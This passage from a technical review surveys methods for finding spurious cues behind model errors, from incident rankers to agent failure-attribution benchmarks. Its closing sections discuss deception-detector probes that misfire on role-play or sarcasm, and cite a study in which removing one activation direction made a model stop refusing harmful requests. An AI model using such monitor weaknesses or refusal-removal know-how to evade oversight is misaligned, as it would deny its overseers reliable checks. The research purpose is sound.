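This control requires the evaluator to know and record the core features, which is often difficult. Pfohl and colleagues also point out that a badly fitted model can pass the controlled comparison. If it ignores the event and uses the other features poorly, the comparison may find no difference. The evaluator then can't tell whether a slice is hard for every model or only for this one.

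Label noise can have a similar effect even when mistakes are equally frequent in both slices. If analysts wrongly mark 1% of harmless cases as incidents, they add 9 false incidents to the 900 real ones with a burst, but 81 to the 100 without. The connection-only ranker's AUC barely changes in the burst slice, from 0.875 to 0.871, but falls to 0.71 in the other slice. A second analyst could check for this by relabeling the supposed incidents without a burst, which are few enough to review in full.

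Missing labels are harder to check. If analysts opened few cases without a burst, the incidents recorded in that slice may be easier to recognise than the ones they never opened. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on both the outcome and the group, even the best model for the observed cases can give wrong probabilities for the full population, and a team can't detect the error from the observed data alone. The team could estimate the size of the error by opening a random sample of the cases analysts skipped.

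## Error analysis when the misleading event type is unknown

Developers can only split their test data by an event type they already suspect. If they don't suspect one, they can start from the cases the ranker orders worst and look for events those cases have in common. They can read the cases themselves or use software that groups similar errors.

### Reading the worst-ranked cases

The manual procedure has five steps:

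1. Take labelled cases that the ranker did not train on, and set half of them aside at random.
2. From the other half, draw the highest-ranked negatives and the lowest-ranked positives.
3. List the event types in each case. A script can do this for a structured log, but free text needs a reader, who shouldn't know how the ranker scored the case.
4. Do the same for correctly ranked cases of each class, and compare how often each event type occurs.
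5. Turn the largest difference into a hypothesis about the ranker, and test it on the cases set aside.

If analysts open the first 1,500 cases of the security queue, incidents among those cases count as correctly ranked, and so do harmless cases further down. For simplicity, the table uses the whole queue instead of half of it.

| Cases | With the burst | With the connection |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 highest-ranked harmless cases | 100% | 45% |
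| Harmless cases outside the first 1,500 | 3% | 5% |
| 100 lowest-ranked incidents | 0% | 80% |
| Incidents in the first 1,500 | 100% | 85% |

The comparison has to be between cases of the same class. All of the 100 highest-ranked harmless cases have the burst of failed logins, compared with 3% of the lower-ranked harmless cases. Comparing the highest-ranked harmless cases with the incidents that the analysts find would not reveal the burst, because all of those incidents have it too.

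Someone who looked only at the harmless cases would also suspect the new outbound connection, which is the core feature. It is about nine times as common in the highest-ranked harmless cases as in the low-ranked ones, because any event that raises the score is more common among high-ranked cases. The two events are easier to tell apart in the lowest-ranked incidents. None of these incidents has the burst, but 80% have the connection, almost the same share as among the incidents that the analysts find.

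The 45 harmless cases that contain both events rank above all other harmless cases, so a developer who read only the top 40 couldn't tell which event was misleading the ranker. A random sample of the 652 harmless cases in the first 1,500 would work better, because all of them have the burst and only 7% have the connection.

The developer can then use the cross-slice AUC on the remaining data to test the hypothesis that harmless cases with a burst outrank incidents without one. If the test confirms it, the ranker depends on the burst or on something that accompanies it. A gap between slices doesn't show that the burst is spurious, so someone who knows how intrusions work has to judge which events belong to them.

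### Mistaking a meeting for an attack

Zhao and Yang's (2022) error analysis of a text classifier, in *Trigger-free Event Detection via Derangement Reading Comprehension*, illustrates the early steps. They trained a language model to identify which of 33 event types, such as attacks, meetings and transfers of money, a news sentence describes. In their study, the event type is the model's output, and the potentially misleading cue is a word in the sentence.

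Wrong or superfluous event types made up 52.9% of the errors on the test articles, and the model over-predicted "Attack" more than any other type. For example, it chose "Attack" instead of "Meet" when officials were discussing a "war resolution". Missing event types accounted for another 28.9% of errors. In a sentence about troops who had seized a town, the model recognised an attack but missed the transfer of ownership when they went on to "secure" oil fields. Attacks were 14.2 times as common in the data as transfers of ownership.

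Zhao and Yang give two reasons for the false attacks: "war" often signals an attack, and "Attack" is the most common event type in the data. If the label's frequency were the main cause, the model would also choose "Attack" too often for ambiguous sentences without warlike words. Comparing the rates of false attacks in sentences with and without such words would help to decide between the two explanations, but the analysis gives only examples. The hypothesis that "war" causes the errors is therefore plausible but still needs to be tested with this comparison and on fresh data.

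The model's training included a step that limits how much it learns from the most common event types. This step raised F1 on the rarer types from 69.1% to 72.4%, but "Attack" remained the most over-predicted type.

### Counting misordered pairs

Unlike a classification error, a ranking error involves two items. The learned ranker in the security queue places a harmless case above an incident in 106,200 of its nine million pairs. Only the harmless case has the burst in 85% of these misordered pairs, compared with 1% of all pairs. Pairs in which only the harmless case has the connection also make up 1% of all pairs, but only 16% of the misordered ones. A script can compare these percentages for every event type in a log.

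Most software for finding groups of errors expects a loss for each item. For a ranker, a developer can define a case's loss as the share of opposite-class cases ranked on the wrong side of it, counting ties as half. An incident with only the connection then has a loss of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for one with only the burst.

### Finding clusters of errors

Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar items on which a model does badly. Many represent each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar items lie close together. They then look for regions with many errors.

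Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, connect each item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and search for a group that has both high losses and many internal connections. Each item i receives a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the item's loss and qᵢⱼ is 1 if item j is one of item i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. A limit on the total weight controls the size of the group, and λ determines how much its coherence counts. Without the second term, the method would simply pick the items with the highest losses, which may have nothing in common.

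The method was tested on a benchmark of 886 image classifiers with known weak slices. Where a spurious correlation had caused the weakness, an average of 47.4% of the ten images that the method placed most firmly in its slice belonged to the true slice, compared with 36.2% for Domino, an earlier method that clusters items by embeddings, labels and predictions. The new method did better on slices that were weak because they were rare (61.1%) or mislabelled (60.6%), so spurious correlations were the hardest of the three. For those, a person looking at the ten images would often see more from outside the slice than from inside it.

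In a more natural test, a classifier recognised blond hair in 76.4% of the photographs of blond people, but in only 33.8% of the photographs in the slice the method found. All the faces sampled from that slice were men's, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women.

This method is among the easiest to adapt because it needs only a loss for each item, and an item's share of wrongly ordered opposites can serve as that loss. The embedding is a bigger obstacle, because incidents without failed logins won't form a cluster if it doesn't represent failed logins distinctly.

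*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead clusters errors by properties that people can name. The method requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts properties of the input, such as a bird's size, and then chooses a label using only those predictions. It identifies the properties whose predictions would change the label most if corrected. It then clusters the misclassified items by the model's predictions for those properties and describes each cluster by the properties that best determine membership.

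On the waterbird and landbird photographs, 78% to 83% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching clusters came from the true weak slice, depending on how the model was trained. Domino's range on the same models was 62% to 72%. The clusters also revealed a second misleading cue besides the background, the bird's size, which an analyst who stopped at "landbirds on water" would have missed. The classifier labelled about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, and one cluster of failures consisted of landbirds that it misclassified as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds.

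A ranker that takes recorded event types as input already has named properties, so it doesn't need a bottleneck to predict them. A ranker that reads raw text would need a bottleneck, along with labels for every property that might matter. In either case, the developer would have to use the change in score instead of the change in the predicted label.

Results vary widely between benchmarks. Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss, reached 32.3% in Yu and colleagues' test of correlation slices but at most 5% on the bird photographs in Konforti and colleagues' tests. Published scores therefore poorly predict how well a method will work on event logs. A team would learn more by planting a known error in its own data and checking whether the method finds it.

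### Hidden subgroups in medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. Each mark was more common in patients with an enlarged heart, and in the most biased version it appeared on 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it on images in which each mark was equally common in both classes.

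Splitting the test images by the recorded lines missed the much larger differences in accuracy caused by the tag. A modified version of Domino, which received neither the marks nor the true diagnoses, found subgroups with matching differences in accuracy. This is good evidence that clustering can find a hidden shortcut when the cue is visible in the embedding.

The results on unaltered images are harder to interpret. The method found groups of X-rays on which accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Splitting the X-rays by age, sex and other recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low. In a set of skin images, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was 5%.

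However, the clustering also used the classifier's predictions, and Bissoto and colleagues gave them more weight for the skin images than for the X-rays. If a group contained only lesions that the classifier called malignant, the classifier's accuracy on that group would be about 2% with these numbers, because malignant lesions are so rare. The group may therefore consist largely of false alarms, with no visual feature in common. Similarly, if a ranker's positives are rare, clustering by score would group the harmless cases at the top of the queue without explaining why they were there.

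### Enumerating combinations of attributes

A method can also list attributes first and check every combination, rather than clustering items and then describing the clusters. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to propose image attributes, such as an object's colour or the clutter behind it, and to tag each image. Its algorithm then searches the combinations from short to long. Adding an attribute can only shrink the slice of images that match a combination, so once a slice falls below ten images, the algorithm skips every longer combination that includes those attributes. This and other optimisations made the search for four-attribute combinations about 510 times as fast as a naive search.

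Enumeration suits event logs because the event types can serve as tags without a language model. But 300 event types form 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million triples, although most of the triples would probably be too rare to keep. The method compares slices by their average performance, so a ranker needs the per-case loss here as well.

Chen and colleagues call a subset of the data an error slice if the model's accuracy on it is more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. On photographs of five kinds of bear, they found 1,086, 499 and 384 such slices for three classifiers. Many of these must overlap, and some are probably due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, a random group of ten images has about a 5% chance of falling that far below the average.

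Adding 500 training images chosen from the weakest slices raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%. The slices as a group were therefore useful for choosing training images, but this result doesn't show which of the 1,086 slices represent a real weakness.

### Using decoys to estimate false findings

A developer who tests 300 event types at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 15 false findings, even if the ranker's errors have nothing to do with any event. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes JANUS, a procedure that adds decoys to estimate how many findings are false.

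The procedure starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and half of the test items. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between items with the property and items without it. To make a decoy, it takes one of the properties and shuffles its yes and no values at random among the items. The decoy is exactly as common as the original, but any link with the errors is accidental. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

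(L/K) × D / R,

where R is the number of real properties whose difference reaches the threshold, in either direction, and D is the number of decoys that do.

Suppose a developer has 300 event types and makes 1,000 decoys. At a threshold of 15 percentage points, 12 event types and 20 decoys pass. About six of the 12 findings are probably false, because 300/1,000 × 20 = 6. At 25 points, four event types and one decoy pass, and the estimated share of false findings falls to 7.5%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%. It then tests the event types that pass on the other half of the items, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten points.

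Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on three sets of questions. In a set of 160 that they designed, the model had to find a code by looking up entries in several tables. Six of the ten properties survived. The largest difference was for questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. Four of the other five surviving properties were combinations that included a long chain, so the six findings amount to about two patterns. The other two sets were public benchmarks, with seven properties for one and 41 for the other, and none survived.

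Decoys had no advantage over older statistical tests in this comparison. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the significance threshold for the number of tests, selected the same six properties as JANUS and, like JANUS, selected none on the public benchmarks. It also raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers shuffled the errors of one public benchmark so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4%. A team that can run the standard test has little reason to prefer decoys, although they are easy to explain and program.

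The benchmark errors may not have been random, even though the analysis found nothing. In simulations with 80 items in each half, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of trials. JANUS would easily confirm the burst, whose frequency differs by 97 points between the high-ranked and low-ranked harmless cases, but it could miss a weaker cue. A team that finds nothing should therefore report how large a difference its sample could have detected.

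To create decoys for a ranker, the developer should shuffle each event type separately within the positives and within the negatives. Shuffling across the whole queue would also remove the event type's link with the outcome, so the decoys would no longer be comparable with the real event types.

### Shortcuts among sound events

A pattern that passes these tests is associated with the model's errors, but the model may not be using it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, look for the cue in the parts of a recording that determine the model's output. Their recordings also resemble event logs more than photographs do, because each one contains a sequence of sounds.

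They paired each of five target sounds with a sound that often accompanies it: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquid with female speech. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the target always came with its companion and another on recordings without the companion. They used recordings in which the sounds occurred together naturally instead of mixing them artificially.

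To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, each classifier trained with a companion sound was tested on recordings with and without that sound. Without it, average recall over target and other clips fell by 0.08 for applause, 0.13 for cars, 0.18 for birds and 0.27 for liquid. The dog classifier's recall didn't fall, so it had apparently not learned to use the clock. Some of the fall for birds may have occurred because the recordings with wind were easier, since a classifier trained without wind also did 0.08 better on them.

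The method for finding the cues didn't use these results. It silenced short segments of a recording, measured how the classifier's output changed, and kept only the most influential tenth of the recording. Six audio-language models described that tenth, and another language model extracted sounds that recurred across 30 recordings. The researchers accepted a sound if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

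The method named laughter, male speech and speaking for the three classifiers that had learned to use them. For birds and wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to identify by listening. For dogs, it correctly did not report the clock, the one companion that the classifier had not learned to use. One such pair is too few to estimate how often the method would raise false alarms, and the audio-language models made other mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion.

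With a structured log, a developer could skip the descriptions and remove one event at a time to see how far the score falls. Large falls would identify influential events, but these would include core features, so a person would still have to decide which are spurious. Removing events could also produce records that never occur in practice, a problem that full intervention tests have to solve.

### Rules that a program can check

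*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines a search for patterns with a test of whether a text classifier depends on them. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern if it is associated with a label after correcting for the number of tests and shows the same association in separate data.

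The method then examines bias-conflicting texts, which contain the pattern but have a label other than the one associated with it. If the classifier chooses the associated label unusually often for these texts, a second language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the rewriting lowers the probability of the associated label, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut.

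One study tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with a label, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither depended on the pattern in which "always" or "every" appeared in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, even though the odds of the associated label were ten times as high with that pattern as without it. A pattern can therefore correlate strongly with a label in the data without a model using it as a shortcut.

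The method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test on film reviews labelled as positive or negative, although they were strongly associated with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the task measures words that express an opinion. The rewritten texts also had to keep their meaning, so they probably expressed the same opinion in other words, which made the classifier's output unlikely to change.

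In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 no longer had the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the method removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each one. The method can also only find cues that can be expressed as a simple program, which excludes cues such as writing style. This matters less for event types, since a simple program can check whether a log contains a given event.

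Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the kind of data used to train and test reward models. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This doesn't make them a spurious cue, because refusing may be the right answer to a dangerous request. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on these patterns, so their results don't show whether any ranker learned to use them.

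## Experiments that move the cue and leave the cause in place

A ranker can badly order cases that contain a certain event type even if it ignores that event, as the connection-only ranker did when the new outbound connection was more common in cases with a burst of failed logins. To distinguish such a ranker from one that relies on the burst, the developer can delete the failed logins from a case, leave the rest of the record unchanged and score the case again. The connection-only ranker's score stays the same, while the learned ranker's score falls by 4.39, the weight of the burst. If the developer did this for all 900 harmless cases with a burst, the learned ranker's AUC against the 100 incidents without one would rise from 0.00 to 0.875.

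The edit is informative only if it leaves the cause of the outcome in place, so the experimenter has to know which part of a record belongs to the cause. This is easiest when someone planted the cause.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction in research on deception and related behaviour in language models. They require an intervention and a test of other explanations to support a claim about why a model behaves as it does, and they treat a detector's accuracy alone as only correlational evidence. As a good example, they cite a study that removed one direction from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its results on general benchmarks hardly changed. They also warn that the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it.

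### Finding the step that made an agent fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by calling tools or sending messages. When a run fails, its developers want to know which step caused the failure. Several benchmarks test whether another model, called a judge, can find that step. In effect, the judge ranks the steps, and only its top choice counts. The judge often has to compare a step with others to tell whether it caused the failure. For instance, if an agent claims to have found a book, only an earlier step may show that it never did.

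In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) propose four tests of whether a high score on such a benchmark reflects this kind of comparison. Let X be a run with steps x₁ to x_T, and let f(X) be the step the judge selects.

**Input restriction** measures how well a predictor finds the faulty step from only part of the run. Most of their predictors score each step separately and choose the highest:

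Ŷ = argmax over t of s(x_t, t, T).

The scorer s receives one step's text, its position and the length of the run, so it can't compare the contents of two steps. If it still finds the faulty step, the benchmark doesn't require comparing the contents of steps.

**Cue following** measures whether the judge's answer moves when the cue moves. Let c(X) be the step that the cue points to, and τ an edit that moves the cue but not the error. Among runs where the judge originally named the cued step and the edit moved the cue, the follow rate is

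F = Pr[f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X))].

**Residual accuracy** is the judge's accuracy on the runs that a cue-only predictor gets wrong. If G is the share of all runs that only the judge gets right, and L the share that only the predictor gets right, then

judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = G − L.

**Aggregation** recalculates the results with a different mix of failures or a different metric, without changing any prediction, to test whether two methods still rank in the same order.

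Only the cue-following test changes the input. The other tests can show that a benchmark fails to distinguish cue use from real checking, but they cannot show which of the two a judge is doing.

### Two cues in a benchmark with planted errors

Who&When Pro, the main benchmark in the audit, contains runs in which its developers injected an error at a known step. Xu and Gao focused on the benchmark's 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps.

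A logistic regression trained on the words and word pairs in each step found the faulty step in all 311 runs when tested on tasks it had not seen. On smolagents, the only other system in the benchmark that records the agent's reasoning, it found 95.2% of 3,276 faulty steps from the reasoning alone. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that received whole runs, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

The wording of the reasoning accounts for most of the classifier's success. Without the reasoning, its accuracy on ALFAgent fell to 21.2%. Deleting stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" and retraining the classifier lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%, and its largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao can't tell whether the words are signs of the mistake itself or of its injection. In one run, the agent argues that a CD can replace a cellphone. A careful reader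 could recognise this mistake from that step and the task. If most errors are like this, the wording is partly a core feature.

The other cue comes from how the benchmark injects errors, not from the mistake itself. The benchmark's developers add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then let the run resume. In ALFAgent, the resumed steps contain no reasoning, so a rule that names the last step with any reasoning is right in 310 of 311 runs (99.7%) without using the steps' text. The rule works only in this system. In smolagents, reasoning nearly always continues to the end, so the rule nearly always names the final step and is right 52.1% of the time.

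### Moving the end of the reasoning

To test whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error. This extended the reasoning to step 30 without moving the error. In one version, they repeated a generic sentence in every field. In the other, a language model wrote a plausible purpose for each action without being told which step was wrong. The table gives each judge's accuracy, with two figures where Xu and Gao trained a model twice from different random seeds.

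| Judge | Original | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untuned | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges, trained on the benchmark's own labels, beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on the original runs. Adding task-related reasoning lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points and the untuned judges' scores by at most 9. To check whether the added text also misled judges for reasons unrelated to the cue, Xu and Gao gave the edited runs to the classifier that reads each step alone and can't tell where the reasoning stops. Its score fell by 9.0 points, so such reasons explain only a small part of the larger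 losses.

The position of the added text also matters. The smaller model's second training run lost 59.2 points when the generic sentence came after the error, but none when it appeared in every step before the error. This control is less informative for the larger model. Its second training run lost only 1.3 points with the sentence after the error, so the control had little effect to remove.

The follow rate alone would have missed this dependence. In each fine-tuned run, at most 26 of the about 310 answers (8.4%) at the old end of the reasoning moved to the new end. Xu and Gao conclude that a judge can depend on a cue without following it, and therefore recommend also reporting the change in accuracy. But for the smaller model, the low rate partly reflects a strict definition of following. Its two training runs lost 304 and 309 correct answers, and 216 and 175 of these moved to step 29,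 one step short of the new end. Allowing an error of one step would have counted most of the lost answers as following the cue. The larger model's lost answers were more scattered, with a median at step 25.

The untuned judges use the agent's reasoning, since removing it lowered their scores by 42 to 46 points, but they don't seem to use its stopping point as a cue. Of their 536 correct answers at the step where the reasoning originally ended, only one moved to step 30 after the generic sentence was added. They also made little use of the most conspicuous wording. In 53 runs, the reasoning at the faulty step explicitly mentions repetition, usually beginning "Repetitive loop". GPT-4.1 found eight of those errors, compared with 175 of the 257 errors in the other runs that had reasoning at the faulty step.

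The fine-tuned judges are the closer comparison for a team that trains a ranker on its own logs. They learned from labels in which one feature of the record almost perfectly identified the positive, and they got nearly perfect scores on held-out runs from the same source. The experiment covers one agent, two models and one method of injecting errors, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

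### How the test set decides the ranking of judges

Residual accuracy is of little use when a cue finds nearly every error. The rule for ALFAgent misses only one run, which none of the untuned judges got right. On 168 runs of an agent that answers questions about videos, always guessing the final step misses 45 errors. GPT-4.1 finds 27 of these, a residual accuracy of 60%, but it misses 39 errors that the guess finds, so its overall accuracy is 7.1 points lower than the guess's.

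The aggregation test gave its clearest result on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes 108 injected errors with 55 failures that agents produced on their own. A classifier that reads only the current step and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural failures, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. GPT-4.1 would have scored higher than the classifier on a benchmark with a larger share of natural failures.

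The same mix determines which method comes first. If injected errors make up a share w of the failures, a classifier trained on a language model's activations leads DeepSeek V4 Pro, an untuned judge, by

13.89w − 23.64(1 − w)

percentage points. The lead is zero at w = 63.0%, close to the benchmark's actual share of 66.3%. The 95% interval for the crossing point runs from 38.1% to 92.0%, so the test set can't establish which method is better even for its own mix.

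Every coding failure in the test set is injected, so the injected errors differ from the natural ones in subject as well as origin. Among 468 failures on agentic tasks, a classifier that read the words of a step found 64.2% of the injected errors, while one that received only features such as position and length found 44.6%. On natural failures, the classifier that read the words had no advantage, finding 58.1% compared with 63.1% for the other. This supports the suspicion that injected errors have recognisable wording.

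Changing the metric can matter as much. Aegis asks for all the faulty agents in a conversation. Naming every agent gives an F1 of 49.2%, calculated over all agents together, and GPT-4.1 gets 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 names exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for naming every agent.

### Labels that nearly always fall on the last step

Position can be a cue even when nobody injects an error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. A baseline that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task. No particular action causes such a failure, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually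 near the end of the run.

For the other failures, replay can identify the decisive step. A program applies the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to find the intended result. It then looks for the agent's first change to the data after which those actions can no longer produce that result. This intervenes on the cause, and the label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the log. Replay could confirm a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On those failures, the accuracy of naming the last step as decisive fell to near chance.

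Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting positional lift,

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule,

where the candidate rules always name the first, middle or last step. They choose the best rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other half. A method with 70% accuracy has a lift of 3 points where the best rule reaches 67%, and −26 points where it reaches 96%. On failures where the agent gave up, the methods they tested gained nothing over the rule, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

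This correction would miss some cues. In ALFAgent, always naming the first step finds 26 of the 311 errors and always naming the penultimate step finds two, so the fine-tuned judges would probably keep most of their apparent gain.

Naagarajan and Streif also changed the source of a possible cue, the language model playing the customer, and ran detectors of failed runs with each model. A detector based on the text of the run had an AUC of 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer, but only 0.547 with an open model. A detector based on the agent's activations went from 0.781 to 0.810. Changing the customer also changes what the agent has to respond to, so this comparison is less clean than editing an existing run. Even so, it suggests that much of the text detector's accuracy depended on which model wrote the customer's messages.

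### Later steps that look worse than the mistake

An agent that passes a wrong argument to a tool may spend its next ten steps on error messages and failed retries, which are more conspicuous than the ordinary-looking mistake that caused them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. A ranker that scores each step separately can place a late retry above the step that caused it. The conspicuous event type is an effect of the mistake, as antibiotic orders are an effect of a doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

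Their method, SOAP, first scores each step by how it differs from typical steps in a collection of failed runs. It then credits earlier steps with some of the suspicion that falls on later ones. A language model reads the run, and its attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text, give an estimate w_{i,t} of how strongly step t depends on step i. The score of step i becomes

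S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i), with B(i) = Σ w_{i,t}S(t) / Σ w_{i,t},

where S is the original score, the sums cover all later steps t, and γ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose four steps have original scores of 1.0, 2.8, 3.0 and 2.0, and the mistake is in step 2. Step 3 depends on step 2 with a weight of 0.9, and step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. With γ = 1, step 2 gains (0.9 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.0)/1.4 = 2.64 and reaches 5.44. Step 3 gains 2.0, the score of the only step after it, and reaches 5.0, so step 2 now ranks first. If step 2 had started at 2.0 instead of 2.8, it would have reached only 4.64 and stayed behind step 3. The correction therefore works best when the mistaken step already has a fairly high score.

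With Qwen3.5-9B as the underlying model, SOAP found between 23.2% and 61.8% of the decisive steps on five sets of runs, more than any other method using that model. One test set has only 29 runs, so SOAP's 12.6-point lead there amounts to fewer than four runs. The main comparison includes prompted judges and trained models but no positional rule, although such a rule can do well on this kind of data. The evidence for SOAP's explanation is less direct. A more direct test would remove the error messages from the later steps, leave the wrong argument in place, and check whether the step-by-step scorer then finds it.

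Xu and Gao's results show why late answers alone are weak evidence for downstream contamination. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 named the wrong step in ALFAgent, the step they named came after the error in 68% and 79% of cases, respectively. But an average of 21 of the 30 steps come after the error, so a wrong step chosen at random would be late about 72% of the time.

### Short, early and literal matches in document search

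A dense retriever represents a query and a document as lists of numbers and scores the document by how similar the two lists are. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested these retrievers with pairs of documents that differed mainly in one property. They started from encyclopedia articles in which annotators had marked facts, for example that a person was born in Brooklyn. Each query asked about one fact, and a single sentence, called the evidence, contained both the name in the query and the answer.

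| Property | First document | Second document | Document with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The evidence alone | The evidence and the rest of the article | First |
| Position | Evidence at the start | Evidence further down | First |
| Literal match | Name written as in the query | Another name for the same thing | First |
| Repetition | Evidence and two sentences that repeat the name | Evidence and two sentences without the name | First |
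| Answer | Sentence with the name and the answer | Sentence with only the name | First for the Dragon models, second for Contriever without supervised training |

The paired t-test uses the first document's score minus the second's for each of 250 queries. The t-statistic is the mean of these differences divided by its standard error, and values beyond ±1.97 are significant at the 5% level. When the queries used short names, the preference for the same short name in the document gave t = 14.4 for a version of Contriever trained on labelled search results and 16.6 for Dragon+. Because t grows with the number of queries, dividing it by √250 makes it easier to interpret. The mean differences are about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations, which are large effects.

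Both documents contain the answer in every test except the answer test, so preferring one of them isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone with a simple question may well prefer one sentence to a whole article. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which only one document had the answer, placed in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The other document repeated the name and had a sentence about it, but didn't contain the answer. Eight models chose the document with the answer in 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

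This is clearly a failure, but it doesn't show which property caused it, because the documents differ in length, repetition, position of the name and amount of unrelated text. The separate tests suggest that length, position and literal matching contribute more than repetition, but they don't show how the effects combine. The length test also doesn't isolate length, because longer documents contain more unrelated text.

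### Sarcasm, recitation and role-play in deception detectors

Some deception detectors are linear classifiers, known as probes, that use a language model's activations to score how deceptive its answer is. Researchers often train them on pairs of honest and deceptive answers, but the deceptive answers can also involve role-play, false statements or a particular instruction. Gupta and colleagues kept these cues and removed the deception. They tested two existing probes on answers that were false or sounded deceptive but weren't meant to mislead anyone, so every answer a probe flagged was a false positive. In the recitation test, for example, the model played an actor rehearsing a scene and repeated a student's false excuse.

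| Type of answer | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recitation | 87–100% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the probe trained on role-play, 4% for the probe trained on instructions to lie or be honest |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing, translating | Below 36% for both probes |

The high rates are strong evidence that these probes don't isolate an intention to deceive, but the low rates are harder to interpret. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the answer lacks one of the cues. The examples of paraphrase and translation also contain honest remarks about the task, whereas the recited answer consists only of the excuse. Those remarks could have lowered the probe's score, because the researchers averaged it over the whole answer. The change of language in translation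 could also have affected the score.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used AUC instead of false-positive rates. They collected 8,916 answers from three models that spoke either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, the model had to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers counted as the positives.

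| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
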